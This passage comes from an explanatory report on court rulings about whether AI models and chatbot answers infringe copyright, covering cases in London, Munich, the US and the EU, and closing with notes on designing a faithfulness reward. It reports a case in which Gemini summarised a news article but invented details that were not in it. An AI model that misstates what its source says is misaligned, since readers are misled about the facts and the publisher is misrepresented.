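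A week before the Munich ruling, the High Court in London rejected most of Getty Images' case against Stability AI, which developed the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty had accepted that there was no evidence of training in Britain and had dropped its claims about both training and outputs, according to Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)*. The main copyright question left was whether the model was an "infringing copy" that Stability had imported or dealt in. Getty argued that making the model's weights would have infringed copyright if Stability had done it in Britain, as Adde (2026) explains in *Getty Images v Stability AI*. Justice Joanna Smith disagreed, ruling that a model that "does not store or reproduce any copyright works" is not an infringing copy (quoted in Engadget's *UK High Court sides with Stability AI over Getty in copyright case*).

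The two courts reached opposite results partly because the facts differed. The Munich court had outputs that matched the lyrics and concluded that the model contained the lyrics. The London judge found that the model in her case had never stored the photographs. Her ruling leaves open how she would have ruled on a model that could reproduce a particular photo almost exactly.

Getty's appeal may not settle that either. Getty argues that a model can be an "infringing copy" even if no actual copy was made (Tobitt, 2025). In the High Court case *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*, Justice Smith gave Getty permission to appeal in December 2025, finding that the argument had a real prospect of success and raised a point no court had considered. The appeal was still pending in May 2026.

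Getty won a small part of its case. The judge found limited trademark infringement because some of the model's images contained versions of Getty's watermark. According to Mondaq, she held Stability responsible, rather than the person who typed the prompt, because Stability controlled the training data.

On July 31, 2026, the Munich court went further in GEMA's case against the music generator Suno. The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the judges compared the model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which loses some detail but still contains the picture or song. They heard research on extracting training data and found that Suno had infringed the rights in six compositions, both in the model and in its outputs. They also considered Suno's training in the United States under US law and found no fair use. Suno had taken the songs from YouTube by getting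 around its download restrictions. Rath's *Klage der Gema* (2026) reports that Suno must pay damages.

The courts in the Suno and London cases disagree about how readily to call a model a copy. The Freelance describes the Suno ruling as a direct contradiction of the London ruling, but the extraction evidence in Munich makes the conflict less direct.

### Infringing output in two US rulings

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, decided on June 23, 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled that training the Claude models on books was fair use. The authors who sued contended that the models retained compressed copies of their books. Alsup assumed for the sake of the ruling that they did, but this didn't change the result. Anthropic had put filters between the models and the public, and the authors did not allege that Claude had given any user an infringing copy. Alsup wrote that the authors would have had a different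 case if Claude had done so.

Alsup sided with the authors on another point, ruling that it was not fair use for Anthropic to download millions of pirated books to build a permanent library. Anthropic then agreed to a $1.5 billion settlement, which does not release claims about outputs.

Two days after the *Bartz* ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same federal district decided *Kadrey v. Meta* in Meta's favor. In this case, the parties had tested Meta's Llama models. Even with prompts designed to extract the text, the models produced no more than about 50 words from any of the 13 authors' books, which Chhabria considered too little to matter.

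The result might have depended on whose books were in the case. Cooper and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B had memorized almost none of Richard Kadrey's *Sandman Slim* but most of the first *Harry Potter* book. Kadrey's books hardly raised the question of whether a model's ability to reproduce a book weighs against fair use, but a court with evidence like that for *Harry Potter* would have had to decide it.

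The judges also disagreed about harm from outputs that copy nothing. Chhabria thought that large numbers of machine-written books could damage the market for the originals enough to defeat fair use, but found that the plaintiffs had offered almost no evidence of this. Alsup rejected this argument and compared it to complaining that schools teach children to write well. If Chhabria's view prevails, preventing verbatim output will not be enough to make training lawful.

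The US Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3*, a pre-publication report of May 2025, treats effective safeguards against infringing output as considerable support for a fair-use defense. Examples include blocking certain prompts, filtering outputs and training models to make infringing output less likely. The report is guidance and does not bind courts.

A filter may help less under the Munich court's approach, because it can keep lyrics from reaching users but leaves the model's parameters unchanged. If the parameters contain a copy, the developer may have to remove the memorized text or keep the model off servers in Germany. The training methods described earlier may not remove that text, since a model trained with ParaPO could still quote when its instructions allowed it.

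### Articles that a system retrieves

When a chatbot retrieves an article, the text is in its input, so nobody needs an extraction test to show where a matching sentence came from. The legal dispute is about the copies made while fetching the article and how closely the answer follows it.

The *New York Post* and Dow Jones, publisher of the *Wall Street Journal*, sued Perplexity in October 2024. They allege that its answer engine copies their articles into an index and repeats them word for word or in close summaries, so readers have no reason to visit the original. They also object to invented passages that Perplexity attributed to them. In August 2025, a New York judge refused to dismiss the case or move it to California. That decision concerned the court's authority over Perplexity and did not address whether the answers infringe. The *New York Times* brought a similar suit in December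 2025.

More than a dozen publishers, including Condé Nast and the *Guardian*, sued Cohere, a Canadian AI company, in February 2025. Cohere asked the court to dismiss the claims over what the publishers call "substitutive summaries", arguing that these shared only facts with the articles and differed from them in style and structure. Judge Colleen McMahon refused in November 2025 because some of the examples in the complaint followed the articles' wording and organization closely enough that a jury could find them substantially similar. At that stage a judge takes the publishers' factual allegations as true, so the ruling means that a close summary can infringe but doesn't decide whether Cohere's did.

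In its report, the Copyright Office is more doubtful about retrieval than about training. It considers retrieval less likely to be transformative when the system summarizes or shortens the retrieved works, such as news articles, than when it links to them. Training on an article helps a model learn patterns from many texts, while a retrieved article may supply most of a single answer, and that answer can replace the article.

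### Like Company v. Google

The first case on generative AI to reach the EU's highest court is also about retrieved news. The Hungarian publisher Like Company sued Google over answers from its chatbot Gemini. In July 2023, one of the publisher's websites reported that a singer named Kozsó wanted to bring freshwater dolphins to an aquarium at Lake Balaton. A user later asked Gemini to summarize the article.

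Rijo (2026) reports in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* that Gemini described a special pool 25 meters long, 15 meters wide and 5 meters deep that would hold 1,000 cubic meters of water. It added that critics were worried about the dolphins and the environment. None of this was in the article. The numbers are also inconsistent, since a pool of that size would hold 1,875 cubic meters.

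Like Company bases its claim on a related right that EU law gives press publishers over online uses of their publications, rather than on copyright in the article. A judgment would therefore not automatically apply to books, songs or photos.

On November 3, 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, an independent adviser to the Court of Justice of the European Union, proposed how the judges should decide. According to the court's summary, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), he reasoned that the publishers' right protects the form in which an article expresses the news, not the facts it reports. In his view, the right is meant to protect the investment in producing the article without giving the publisher a monopoly on the news.

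On this view, a chatbot can infringe copyright either by accessing an article unlawfully, for example by getting around a paywall, or by giving an answer that reuses the article's form of expression so recognizably that the user no longer needs to read the original.

The second test requires more than an answer that satisfies the reader. The fresh summary of the bridge story might tell readers everything they wanted to know, but it would still seem to be allowed because it takes the facts and not the reporter's way of telling them. A short quotation from a long investigation might also be allowed, because the reader would still need the article. The clearest infringement would be an answer that closely follows a whole article.

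According to Rijo, the Advocate General thinks a paraphrase can still infringe copyright, and he rejects Google's argument that publishers who leave articles freely accessible have implicitly agreed to their reuse. But Like Company produced only one example, the dolphin summary, which was unfaithful to its source, and he finds that it probably does not meet the test for infringement.

He would hold the chatbot's provider responsible if infringing uses are inherent in its business model or if it has not taken credible and effective measures against them. The publisher's separate right to make articles available to the public would generally be infringed only if the articles' form of expression were systematically recognizable in the chatbot's answers.

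The Hungarian court also asked about training. Advocate General Szpunar calls those questions hypothetical because nothing shows that Google trained Gemini on Like Company's articles. He nevertheless says that the mining exception generally permits training on protected works. His view is more favorable to developers than the Munich court's, which is that the exception covers only building the dataset. Cornelißen (2026), in *EuGH-Gutachten*, notes that developers still may not collect works from obviously illegal sources such as pirate sites. Szpunar warns that some of his views on the hypothetical questions are provisional.

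At the March 2026 hearing, Hong reported, a judge also asked whether Google accepted that a chatbot might repeat memorized text. Google's lawyer acknowledged that this could not be completely ruled out with statistical systems but said there was no evidence that it had happened in this case. But an answer based on a retrieved article can infringe even if the model memorized nothing.

The opinion does not bind the court's judges, who began deliberating after receiving it. They often follow such advice, but the case has weaknesses as a precedent. The European Copyright Society, a group of legal scholars, called the facts in the referral murky and urged the judges to be cautious. Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, counts 34 assumptions about the market in the opinion and finds no source for 18 of them. The central assumption is that publishers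 can bargain with companies like Google, but no competition authority has found that they can.

### What this means for a faithfulness reward

None of these rulings concerned a training reward, so any lesson for reward design must be inferred from how courts and advisers treated models and their outputs. The table applies the distinction between facts and expression to five possible answers about the bridge. The third column uses the five-word rule from Pham and colleagues.

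| Answer | Supported by the article? | Copied under the five-word rule? | Reporter's expression |
|---|---|---|---|
| The article's first sentence | Yes | Yes | Repeated exactly |
| The same sentence with "after" changed to "when" | Yes | Yes | Repeated almost exactly |
| "On Tuesday the council shut the Mill Lane footbridge when inspectors discovered that two of its supports had corroded." | Yes | No | New words, similar order |
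| "Corroded supports have shut the Mill Lane footbridge for about six weeks; walkers can detour by Station Road." | Yes | No | New words and order |
| "The council will replace the bridge next year." | No | No | Not used |

An ordinary faithfulness reward accepts the first four answers and rejects the fifth, and it may score the exact copy higher than the fresh summary. The exact copy is more likely to raise a copyright problem, although a single factual sentence may have little protection. The invented claim is unlikely to infringe copyright, even if it is misleading. A developer who cares about both copying and invented claims therefore needs to measure them separately.

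Penalizing matching words addresses the first two answers but not the third, which Authored-Sentence Credit would reward. A model could reword a long feature article in the same way, sentence by sentence, and still keep the writer's structure and much of the phrasing. The publishers suing Cohere object to summaries like this.

Penalizing similarity of meaning would discourage restating facts, which the law allows, because two accurate accounts of the same event must mean nearly the same thing. A better test would compare the order, emphasis and distinctive phrasing of whole passages, but no simple score reproduces a court's judgment about them.

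Copying is also lawful in many ordinary cases. A user may ask for exact quotations from their own contract, a public-domain novel or an article that the developer has licensed. A reward that penalizes every match would make the model worse at these tasks without any legal benefit. The penalty could instead depend on the source and the user's request.

A copy test that checks only the input also misses memorized text. Suppose a retrieved passage gives the plot of a novel, and the model answers with a sentence it memorized from the novel during training. Because the sentence isn't in the passage, Authored-Sentence Credit would treat it as the model's own and give it credit if the passage supports it. To catch this, a developer would also have to search the training data or a collection of protected works.

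If the EU judges adopt the proposed rule on responsibility, a provider may have to show that it took effective measures against infringing answers. That would presumably be harder if there were evidence that it knowingly trained a chatbot with a reward that increased copying and did nothing to limit the effect.
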